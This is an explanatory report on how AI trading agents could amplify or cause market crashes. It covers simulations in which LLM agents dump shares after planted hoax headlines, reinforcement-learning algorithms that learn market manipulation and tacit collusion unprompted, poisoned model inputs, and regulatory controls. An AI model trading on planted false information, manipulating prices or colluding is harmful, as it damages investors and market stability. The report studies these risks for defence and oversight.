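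The regulators traced the crash to a fund manager's program that began selling E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500, at 2:32 p.m. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had 75,000 contracts to sell, worth $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then passed them back and forth among themselves, which increased trading volume. The program then sold faster because its rules tied its pace of selling to trading volume, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains.

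By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over those 13 minutes, all longer-term sellers together had sold a net 80,000, while longer-term buyers had bought only 50,000. Buy orders for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. Then the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let buyers return. Prices recovered after the pause, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. The missing buyers therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the program's sales.

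Many individual stocks had their own crisis a little later. So many market makers had withdrawn that some orders traded against stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a cent that market makers posted only to meet their obligation to quote prices.

How much one spoofer contributed to the crash is still disputed. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who had traded E-Minis from London on the day of the crash. His program kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close. These orders, worth about $200 million, made buyers look even scarcer than they were. But Sarao had done the same on many other days without causing a crash, and the fund's program was actually selling about 20 times as much. His guilty plea in 2016 doesn't settle the matter, because spoofing is a crime whether or not it causes a crash.

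### The pauses that followed

The SEC introduced pauses for single stocks in June 2010 and later replaced them with Limit Up-Limit Down, which it approved in 2012. A large stock may not trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. Most smaller stocks have a limit of 10%. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

Another rule halts trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 2010 crash took the main indices down by 9% or more, so a repeat would now cross the first threshold. Regulators also banned stub quotes and required brokers to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange.

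### How three language models react to a headline

The traders in the 2010 crash used programs with fixed rules. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested whether LLM trading agents could cause a similar crash. They first measured how three language models trade: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and Google's gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). They then simulated a market containing hundreds of agents that traded as these models did.

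Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave recent prices for Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil shares, which had changed by −6% to +6% in five minutes. The account held 300 shares, either just bought or at a 3% loss. Half the descriptions also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. A model like Luna can therefore start a crash but can't deepen one, whereas DeepSeek can do both.

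The exact story mattered little, since Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases after a false report of a chief executive's resignation or of a cut in expected profits. They sold even when the prompt described a team of analysts and a risk manager who urged caution. Wang and Saxena's conclusion that systems with several agents inherit the same weakness seems too strong, because the prompt only described a team. In their later test of real groups of agents, false information changed only 9% of the most robust group's decisions.

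The researchers also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real prices. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model sold.

| Planted item | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation (invented) | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013 | 99% | 96% | under 4% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | 99% | 90% | under 4% |
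| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Luna usually responded that the AP and Pentagon items needed confirmation, but it always treated the press release as true.

The AP tweet in this test said "the President" instead of "Barack Obama". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had apparently learned about the hoax in training. Tests that reuse famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look more sceptical than it would be about a new one.

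### A simulated market with hundreds of agents

The simulated market trades one asset, worth a constant $100, for an hour. Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and decides once every 240 seconds, though the agents don't all decide at the same moment. Wang and Saxena chose this interval because TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. The agents buy, sell or hold with the probabilities measured in the first experiment.

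Value traders push the price back towards $100. For every dollar the price is below that level, they buy 80 shares a second. Steady selling therefore holds the price down by

fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80.

Rapid selling can turn an amount of shares the market could absorb into a crash. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which gives a fall of $2.50. The simulation produced a fall of 2.6%. If 400 agents holding the same total all sell within one four-minute cycle, the rate is 500 a second and the fall is $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, about 9.6%, presumably because each agent sells its 300 shares in a single order and because price impact in this market rises up to fivefold when prices become volatile.

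The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The false report of an SEC investigation reached about 93% of the agents, to match the share of published designs that take in news. It barely moved the price in a market without agents. When the market contained 100 DeepSeek agents, only one of the 50 runs crashed. The share of runs that crashed rose to 30% when there were 150 agents and to 92% when there were 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models the agents followed. The real hoaxes had similar effects when they fooled the model.

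In a typical run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 around four minutes after the headline and recovered within minutes. The agents' owners still lost 5.2% of their holdings on average, because the agents sold near the bottom. Someone who had sold the stock short before posting the headline could have profited at their expense.

### Crashes without an attacker

Agents that sell when prices fall can also deepen a crash that somebody else started. Wang and Saxena simulated a shock like the one in 2010, in which a program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without agents, the price fell 9.2% and recovered. It fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. In the earlier formula, the effect of 400 agents corresponds to an *r* of 0.47, since 9.2 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 17.3.

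The slower program lowered the price by only 2.6% on its own, but with 300 DeepSeek agents it caused a flash crash in 94% of runs. It took about 800 Gemini agents to do similar damage, because they bought part of the dip. Luna agents made no difference.

These results rest on only nine answers for each market situation. To see how much that matters, the researchers redrew the answers at random 30 times. The 17.3% fall stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most redraws, but the result for 800 Gemini agents ranged from no crashes to a crash in every run.

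### Which controls stopped the crashes

Wang and Saxena tested the exchange pause for large stocks and three controls that a broker or an agent's owner could add. None requires a language model to make a decision.

- An order freeze blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- Hard limits cap an agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%.
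- Source corroboration makes an agent ignore a headline until a second source confirms it.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Slow sell program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
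| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Corroboration prevented every headline crash but had no effect on the other two kinds, in which the agents reacted to prices. It also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. Hard limits stopped agents from deepening a fall, but 6% of headline runs still crashed because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

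The order freeze was the best single control, but it reacts to very small moves. It triggers when the price falls by three times the typical one-minute change, which is less than 0.25% in this market. Even in calm hours, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. Real prices jump suddenly more often than the simulated ones, so false alarms would probably be more common. An attacker could also trigger the freeze. By the square-root rule, moving the price 0.25% takes about 1.6% of a day's trading volume, or $78,000 in a stock that trades $5 million a day.

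To check whether a freeze would trap investors in a stock that deserves to fall, the researchers tested true bad news that lowered the asset's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and investors ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

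The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the price did not stay at the limit for 15 seconds. The simulation used the 5% limit for large stocks, although its market behaves like that of a thinly traded stock. A real stock like that would usually have the 10% limit and be even less likely to pause. The pause did start in the 2010-sized crash and reduced the damage, but the agents still made the fall worse.

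### Why a limit should stop trading instead of selling

Stop-loss orders work well for a single small investor, because their sale hardly moves the price. Wang and Saxena gave every simulated agent a stop-loss at 3% and ran all three shocks with all three models. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half.

The arithmetic of the simulation explains why. Each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004 before value traders respond. If a 3% fall triggers the stop-loss orders of all 400 agents at once, their 120,000 shares lower the price by at least

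120,000 × $0.0004 = $48.

Even if the agents' selling thresholds differ slightly, the first sales push the price down to the next agents' thresholds, and their sales push it down further. A limit that only stops an agent from trading breaks this chain, because an agent that reaches it sells nothing more. The investor keeps the shares and bears any further loss, but also benefits if the price recovers.

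The size of the collapse is probably exaggerated, because real investors set their stop-loss orders at different levels and price impact under the square-root rule grows more slowly than the number of shares sold. The general problem is still real, and it would be worst among customers who accept the same default setting from one broker.

### What published agent designs lack

Wang and Saxena chose these controls because they had found that published designs lacked them. They rated 15 academic trading agents on how well each could anticipate a crash, react to it, limit losses and recover. No design got full marks in any of the four areas, and 12 of the 15 scored zero in at least one. None of the 15 describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model.

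A paper may leave out a control that the program has, so the researchers also examined the code of the seven designs for which it was available. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. One lacked the risk-management agent described in its paper. Four stored the agent's memory without checking what was written there, and two ran code written by the model without isolating it from the rest of the computer.

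None of the seven releases, which are research prototypes, can place an order by itself, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account has to add that ability. The broker's own checks then apply. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. These rules would catch an agent that tried to spend far too much, but selling 300 shares that the customer owns breaks no such limit.

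Rules also don't guarantee that controls work. Wang and Saxena describe how outdated code at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million market orders within 45 minutes in August 2012. The firm lost more than $460 million. No attacker was involved, and the market access rule requiring such controls was already in force.

### How many agents would a real market need?

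The 400 agents together hold $12 million of one stock. Wang and Saxena compare their simulated market to a thinly traded stock, and the square-root rule gives a rough idea of how thin. If selling $12 million of a stock with 2% daily volatility lowers its price by 2.6%, the stock trades about

$12 million / (2.6 / 2)² ≈ $7 million a day.

The agents' shares would amount to well over a day's trading in the stock, far outside the rule's usual range, so this figure is only a rough guide.

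In deeper markets the required number grows in proportion. The researchers found that a market five times as deep needed 1,500 agents for a headline to crash it every time. They point out that this is only about 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, while the average agent account at Robinhood holds about $1,700 in total. Measured in money, the comparison is much less alarming:

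| Daily trading in the stock | Simulated agents needed | Value of their shares | Share of all money in Robinhood's agent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 300 | $9 million | 4% |
| $35 million | 1,500 | $45 million | 18% |
| $10 billion | about 420,000 | about $13 billion | about 50 times the total |

The last row extends the pattern far beyond the depths the researchers tested. The first row looks possible if many agents crowd into the same small stock, as retail investors sometimes do. The second would require the agents to put nearly a fifth of their combined money in one company. The third is far from feasible for now, though the money agents manage could grow quickly.

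All three rows concern a single stock. The simulation contains only one asset, so its "market crash" is a fall in one stock, the second of the four levels of harm. The best comparison for a market-wide fall is 2010, when the fund's program was selling $4.1 billion of futures on a day when traders were already nervous. The agent accounts at Robinhood hold about $250 million, a sixteenth as much, and the market has grown several times larger since 2010. Professional firms' forecasting models control far more money, but nobody has measured how much they would sell in response to the same false signal.

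### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Wang and Saxena varied one assumption at a time, using the DeepSeek agents and usually 30 runs. The table shows some of the results.

| What changed | Headline runs that crash, 200 agents | Headline runs that crash, 400 agents | 2010-sized crash, no agents → 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 100% | 9.2% → 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2% → 35.9% |
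| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4% → 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% → 8.6% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 9.2% → 17.3% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 9.2% → 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 9.2% → 14.1% |
| Each agent decides every 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% → 13.3% |

Faster agents made the crash worse, because they sold again before value traders could respond. Mixing the models gave little protection, since the headline fooled all three. Telling the agents to behave like different kinds of investor helped more, because those acting as value investors or long-term savers held on to their shares. But those acting as trend-followers caused a new problem, as even Luna agents then deepened the 2010-sized crash.

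The last row is the most important for real markets because agents built by different people don't share a decision cycle. Spreading the agents' orders over ten minutes instead of four prevented most crashes with 400 agents, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Dividing each agent's sale into four smaller orders also only raised the number of agents needed for a crash. It prevented every headline crash with 200 agents and none with 400.

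The researchers also checked whether fixed probabilities were a fair substitute for a real model. They let Luna make each decision in the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, as often as with the fixed probabilities.

Other assumptions stayed the same throughout. Every agent starts with shares in the same company, and no agent looks for a second report unless the corroboration control is on. Both assumptions make a crash easier. But the value traders always know what the asset is worth and never run out of money, so the simulated price recovers more reliably than a real one might.

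### Other ways correlated orders could distort a market

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (October 2026), Wang and Saxena discuss what many misled agents might do to a market. One false item made their test agent trade about $16,000 of stock, so they estimate that *N* agents reading the same feed would trade *N* × $16,000, or $2.4 billion for 150,000 accounts. But the test agent could spend $20,000, roughly twelve times what the average Robinhood agent account holds, so the realistic maximum is closer to the $250 million in those accounts.

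False information that fools many trading agents at once could distort the market in four ways. A burst of orders in one direction could start a price trend that other programs follow. It could also inflate trading volume, which some investors treat as a sign of real interest. If the attacker posted the false information shortly before the close, the orders could distort the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings and which settles some derivatives. Finally, agents that place limit orders could make the order book look lopsided, as a spoofer does. Each agent would be placing genuine orders, so surveillance software that looks for fake ones might miss the pattern.

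These claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and Wang and Saxena leave open how many agents it would take to push a thin order book into a crash. Their September simulation gives one answer for one kind of market. The closing price may be the easiest target, since a single firm's orders moved a whole index in the alleged manipulation of India's closing auction.

### When the manipulator is a trading model

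In all these cases a person decides to attack, but research at the Wharton School suggests that trading algorithms could learn to manipulate a market by themselves. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulations he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their algorithms use reinforcement learning, trying different trades, recording the profit and gradually favouring whatever worked best. A basic version reacts only to past results, while a more advanced one also anticipates how its trades will affect later prices, which the researchers call planning.

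Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, put a few planning algorithms into a market with trend-following investors and with arbitrageurs who have limited means to correct prices. The algorithms receive information about the asset's true value. When that value rises, they buy more than the news justifies and push the price too high. Trend-followers buy into the rise, the algorithms sell to them, and the price drops back to the true value. After bad news the scheme works in reverse, and the price first falls too far.

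Each algorithm learns that the scheme is profitable as long as the others take part, without communicating with them or being told to manipulate anything. This is a problem for laws that depend on intent, such as the American ban on spoofing, because the algorithm's owner may have instructed it only to make a profit.

Unlike the earlier attacks, this one requires neither false news nor knowledge of any particular victim's model, because it exploits a habit that many traders share. The attacker does need capital, good information about the asset and the ability to place orders. The attack also doesn't need the precision that makes adversarial examples hard to produce by trading, since a trend-follower responds to any clear rise or fall.

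A related study by the same researchers found that simpler algorithms can learn to hold back from competing. In quiet markets, each one learned that aggressive trading would provoke the others. In noisy markets, the algorithms abandoned aggressive strategies after a few bad results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In both cases the market became less liquid, meaning that a given order moved the price further, so a sudden wave of sales would do more damage.

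Goldstein argues that such experiments are more credible than laboratory studies of people, because an algorithm can't tell a simulation from a real market. That is reasonable for the algorithms, but the other simulated traders also have to resemble real ones. A program trained in an artificial market can learn to exploit quirks that real markets don't have, as the one that beat a learned order-book simulator did. Learning by trial and error with real money is also expensive, and real trend-followers may change their rules after losing repeatedly.

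LLM trading agents could be among the victims. The DeepSeek agents that sold after a fall behaved like trend-followers, and planning algorithms might learn to push a price down until those agents sold, then buy their shares cheaply. Nobody appears to have tested the two together in a simulated market.

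## How authorities assess the systemic risk

Central banks and market regulators have to imagine an attack, estimate the damage it would do, and compare the danger with others they must consider. They can't judge it from past losses because confirmed attacks on trading models are hard to find.

### From a threat model to a risk scenario

A threat model describes how a scenario starts, including who attacks, what they can reach and what they need. The assessor then makes four estimates. Exposure is the amount of money that the misled models control. Spread is how far their trades move prices and lead other people to trade. Losses depend on who holds the falling shares, especially whether they borrowed to buy them. Protection is anything that would interrupt this sequence of events, such as a trading pause.

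The threat model also helps the assessor judge how likely the attack is. Almost anyone could post a false headline, whereas few people control a broker's data feed. The AFM uses a simpler format, which describes each risk as developments, conditions and behaviour that can lead to undesirable outcomes, then places it on a chart of likelihood against potential impact. Poisoned data is one of the risks on the chart. The format doesn't list the attacker's access, knowledge or resources separately, so a reader can't tell which attacker the AFM assumed when it judged the likelihood.

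Attacks also differ from accidents in their timing. Suppose a false report would cause losses of $10 million on nine days out of ten and $500 million on the tenth, when traders are nervous. If such reports appeared at random, the average loss would be

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 500 = $59 million.

An attacker who can recognise a nervous day will wait for one and cause the full $500 million loss. An assessor who multiplies an average loss by a probability will therefore underestimate the damage such an attacker would cause.

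### A false announcement, worked through

An attacker could take over a news agency's account and falsely announce a government decision that would hurt most companies. Trading agents and news-reading programs at many firms could then respond by selling shares. The false tariff post of April 2025 is a recent parallel, although it pushed prices up.

The first wave of selling is

first sales = M × a × b × d.

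M is the money managed by systems that read public posts and can trade without a person's approval. The announcement reaches a share *a* of these systems, a share *b* of those sell, and each seller sells a share *d* of its holdings. With invented values of M = $100 billion, *a* = 50%, *b* = 60% and *d* = 50%, the first sales total $15 billion.

The square-root rule gives a rough idea of the effect on prices. For a whole market that trades $500 billion a day and has a daily volatility of 1%, with c = 1, the first fall is

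1% × √(15 / 500) ≈ 0.17%.

Further selling multiplies this by 1 / (1 − r), where *r* is the extra fall that each 1% fall causes. Only M and *r* vary in the table.

| Money the systems control | First sales | Total fall if r = 0.5 | Total fall if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.11% | 0.55% |
| $100 billion | $15 billion | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| $1 trillion | $150 billion | 1.1% | 5.5% |

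The largest result is 50 times the smallest, and the bottom row is outside the range in which researchers have observed the rule. Even this spread may be too narrow. In the flash crash of 2010, the main indices fell 5% to 6% while one program sold about $1.9 billion of futures. That fall was about ten times the larger figure in the top row. The rule describes orderly trading, so it didn't fit a market from which buyers had withdrawn.

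To estimate how a fall in prices would damage the wider economy, the authority needs to know who has borrowed. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares, bought with $80 of borrowed money and $20 of their own, and the lender requires the investor's own money to make up at least 20% of the holding. A 5% fall leaves $95 of shares and $15 of the investor's own money. That $15 can support a holding of only $75, so the investor has to sell $20 of shares, about a fifth of what is left. Sales like this raise *r*, and if the price falls too quickly for the investor to sell in time, the lender loses money as well.

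Authorities monitor borrowing in financial markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, found that hedge funds' borrowing remained high by historical standards. It also cites market intelligence that hedge funds' selling to reduce their debts had contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, said in August that growing use of borrowed money in bond and share markets could amplify a future fall. These warnings cover falls from any cause, so they are useful for this scenario even though they were not written about attacks on trading models.

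### Which figures are missing

The next table compares the figures the scenario needs with what is publicly available. Supervisors may hold more in confidence.

| Figure needed | What is publicly available |
|---|---|
| Money that AI systems can trade without approval | Robinhood's total for its customers' agents; surveys of professional firms count firms or uses |
| Share of systems the false claim would reach | 14 of 15 academic designs take in news; those designs may not resemble what firms use |
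| Share that would sell | Experiments on a few models, with results from under 10% to 100% |
| Share of holdings they would sell | Three language models, which nearly always sold everything |
| Normal trading volume and volatility | Detailed market data |
| Further selling set off by the fall | Partial data on borrowing; each broker knows its own customers' stop-loss orders |
| Controls that would stop the selling | Exchange rules; little about firms' own controls |

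The best recent figures on autonomy come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, published in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the financial firms that completed the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The shares total more than 100%, so firms could evidently give more than one answer.

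The percentage of firms that use autonomous agents is a poor guide to how much money those firms manage. Suppose 98 firms manage $1 billion each and two manage $100 billion each. If only the two large firms use autonomous agents, the survey figure is 2%, but those firms manage about two-thirds of the money. The figures also cover financial services in general, including firms that never trade shares.

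The surveys can't be compared directly, because the European markets authority's figure of 5% for highly autonomous AI is a share of uses, while the British figure of 2% is a share of firms. Alexander and Xiao (2026) also point out in *An agentic bank?* that agentic AI has no clear definition, and they advise treating claims about its adoption with caution.

In October 2025 the FSB (2025) delivered a report to the G20 on how authorities can monitor the adoption of AI and the weaknesses that come with it. *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, a blog post by elmerdata, says the report proposes common definitions across countries, direct and indirect measures of adoption, and data on which widely used models and suppliers would be hard to replace. It also says the FSB judged authorities' monitoring to be at an early stage. Data on shared suppliers would help to estimate how similar firms'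 models are, but the scenario would still lack a figure for M, the amount of money those models can trade.

### What officials mean by AI risk

Many warnings that AI threatens financial stability concern the shares and debts of AI companies rather than trading models. The Bank of England says the financing of AI investment has become complex, circular and opaque, which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. A fall in AI companies' shares could make the market more vulnerable to an attack, but it is a separate risk.

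Authorities are giving cyberattacks on institutions the most urgent attention. In an August 2026 letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, called the effect of the most advanced AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system (FSB, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had explained why in June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). AI is uncovering many software flaws, which institutions and their suppliers have to repair quickly. If a bank is slow to install a supplier's repair, criminals can study the repair to work out what the flaw was. Breeden wants authorities to treat a disruption that hits several firms at once as more likely than before.

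Other authorities list similar concerns. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) points to rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, and Canada's bank regulator have also flagged AI as a threat to stability. The article lists high share prices, retail investors' borrowing and cyber weaknesses as concerns.

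The other common worry is that similar models will react alike even without an attacker. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that firms using advanced AI strategies might inadvertently build up similar positions and then act alike under stress. Breeden raises the same concern about agents that respond to the same triggers, and adds that their aims might drift from what their owners or the public want. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to British financial stability, considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. Business Quarter reports the committee's view that harm could follow even if every agent worked as intended.

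Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, goes further and warns that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji produced collusion and less liquid markets, although their agents learned by trial and error and were not language models.

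Authorities give much less attention to deliberate attacks on trading models. Breeden's speech discusses the other two risks at length but doesn't mention such attacks. The AFM is the clearest exception. It lists poisoned data, including both corrupted training data and manipulated live inputs, as a separate systemic risk.

The AFM's evidence concerns the route such an attack would take, not a successful attack. It cites a 2025 analysis of 680 million citations by AI systems, which found that the systems often relied on sites where anyone can post. More than 6% of citations by Perplexity, an AI search service, were to the forum Reddit. The AFM also mentions Moltbook, a social network where AI agents generate and amplify posts on a massive scale. These are general-purpose services, so the figures show how exposed an agent that searches the web might be, but don't measure what trading firms'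 models read.

Part of the reason for the neglect may be that these attacks concern both cybersecurity teams and economists who study market stress, but neither group is clearly responsible for them. Cybersecurity teams look for intruders, such as someone who alters a broker's data feed, but a false post or a misleading order involves no break-in. The economists ask whether models will react alike to a genuine shock, but may not consider that an attacker could exploit that similarity by choosing the shock, such as a public post, and its timing.

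### Whether official exercises include an attacker

The Bank of England already has most of the tools such a test would need. Breeden describes multi-round exercises in which market participants decide what to do, learn what the others did and decide again. A separate stress test examines how firms would cope with cyber and operational disruption. The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos. The project has agents built on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, to find out which features of their design lead them to trade alike.

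Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the charge in April and said its tests would focus on herding, in which many traders make the same move at once. Claw Times, a small news site, adds that the Bank is including AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests, but doesn't describe the scenarios.

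None of these descriptions mentions an attacker who feeds false information to trading models. Project Logos researchers could add one with little extra work by giving some of the agents a false report, varying the share that receives it, and recording how far the price falls. Ross and colleagues did something similar with false comments, but every agent in their market was a copy of one model. A central bank could use a more realistic mix of models, particularly if firms told it which ones they use.

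In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, value traders always bought when the price fell below what the asset was worth. Simulations can't show whether real investors would do the same, but authorities could use the exercises with human participants to ask pension funds and market makers whether they would buy during an unexplained fall, and how long they would wait.

### The alleged attacks of March 2025

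The Atlantic Council article suggests that someone caused the unusual trading Western institutions detected in March 2025 by subtly altering data and market signals, which distorted models' predictions and created small opportunities for profit. If it were true, this claim would transform the assessment of systemic risk.

The article omits almost every element of a threat model, including who the attacker was, which models were the target and how the attacker reached them. "Poisoning" often means corrupting a model's training data, but the description would also fit a tampered live feed or ordinary spoofing. The article also omits the size of any loss, which an assessor would need to judge the scale.

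The article's wording also becomes more certain as it goes on. It first describes the trading events as "suggesting" an attack, then says in the next sentence that the episode "demonstrates" that such efforts are now a form of financial warfare. The article then states that a single universal perturbation can fool trading models. Researchers have shown this on models they trained themselves, but that doesn't show that anyone used the method in March 2025.

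Unusual trading has many harmless causes, including software faults and late data. Suppose that poisoning causes one in 1,000 unusual events, and that an investigation correctly flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The chance that a flagged event was really an attack is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

All three inputs are invented. A higher rate of attacks would raise the result. Similar reports from several institutions would also raise it, unless the institutions shared a data supplier, since one supplier's fault could mislead them all.

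The AFM's chapter on poisoned data, published 13 months later, illustrates the danger with the citation analysis, Moltbook and the false tariff post rather than these incidents. The omission is weak evidence against the claim, because a Dutch regulator might not know about confidential events elsewhere or be free to discuss them. A named institution, a regulator's statement, or saved copies of the altered data that differ from the exchange's own records could provide stronger evidence for the claim. Until such evidence appears, assessors can use the claim as a reason to ask institutions whether they have seen such events, but they should not count it as a known case when estimating how often attacks occur.

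### The view that the fears are overstated

Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk at that time from the use of AI in financial markets, though he named herding as something to watch. This doesn't contradict his warning a year later, which concerned what autonomous agents could do.

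The main argument against alarm is that few professional firms let AI trade freely. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and in November the Financial Policy Committee still considered its use in systemically important functions limited. If M is small, a false announcement can fool every agent and barely move the market.

Markets have also coped with real shocks. The Bank of England's November report says that since July the conflict in the Middle East has continued to disrupt energy markets, government borrowing costs have risen, and expectations for AI companies have swung repeatedly. Some weaknesses amplified the price movements, but the effects on other markets were limited. This suggests that the financial system can absorb losses well, though none of those shocks was designed to mislead trading models.

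AI may make some price falls less severe. The AFM explains that market makers with better forecasts run less risk of trading against someone who knows more, so they can keep offering to buy and sell when prices are volatile. More willing buyers would mean a lower *r*. An attack that corrupts those forecasts could remove this benefit, because the same market makers might then withdraw together.

The calmer view is convincing as a description of professional markets in 2026. It is less useful as a forecast, since Breeden also said that firms' limited use of autonomous AI could change quickly. It also relies on the same incomplete data as the warnings. Without a measure of how much money AI systems trade, authorities can't be sure that the amount is small.

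### Proposals for limits, reports and tests

Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to trading pauses or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. To stop only AI agents, an exchange would have to know which orders come from them. The AFM suggests that every agent able to place or cancel orders should have a responsible person or company on record, and that agents should pass on their regulatory status to any agents they create. Such a register could allow an exchange to stop AI agents without stopping other traders.

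A switch could also do harm. If AI systems provide many of the offers to buy, turning them all off while prices are falling would remove those buyers, and a lack of buyers made the 2010 crash worse. A rule that blocks only new sales by agents would avoid this problem, but an attacker could trigger either measure, as with the simulated order freeze.

Better incident reports would cost less. The FSB has developed 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, and Business Quarter says they include incident management. A useful report of an attack on a model would record what the attacker changed, how they gained access, which model erred and whether a trade followed. Firms could file reports in confidence, and the authority could publish only totals. If such a system had existed in March 2025, regulators could have compared the institutions' accounts and checked whether the institutions shared a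 supplier.

The AFM wants firms to record each version of a self-learning model, when they retrained it, how they changed its objective and when a person intervened. These records would help investigators tell whether a model had been attacked or had gradually changed by itself. The AFM also proposes that surveillance for market abuse should cover the data that models use, as well as orders and company announcements. European law already bans "any other behaviour" that sends false or misleading signals about a financial instrument, and the AFM thinks regulators may need to reinterpret this phrase to cover poisoned data.

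The Atlantic Council article is more optimistic about active defence. It proposes cryptographic proof of which data and hardware produced a model, and a joint unit in which the United States and its allies would share information about attacks. The SEC, the CFTC and the Federal Reserve would only observe, to protect their independence. This seems a weakness, because the SEC and the CFTC have the powers and experience to investigate suspicious orders. The article also recommends "canary orders", test trades that might provoke a revealing response from an attacker's programs. Placing such orders on an American futures exchange could break the ban on spoofing if the defender meant to cancel them before they filled.

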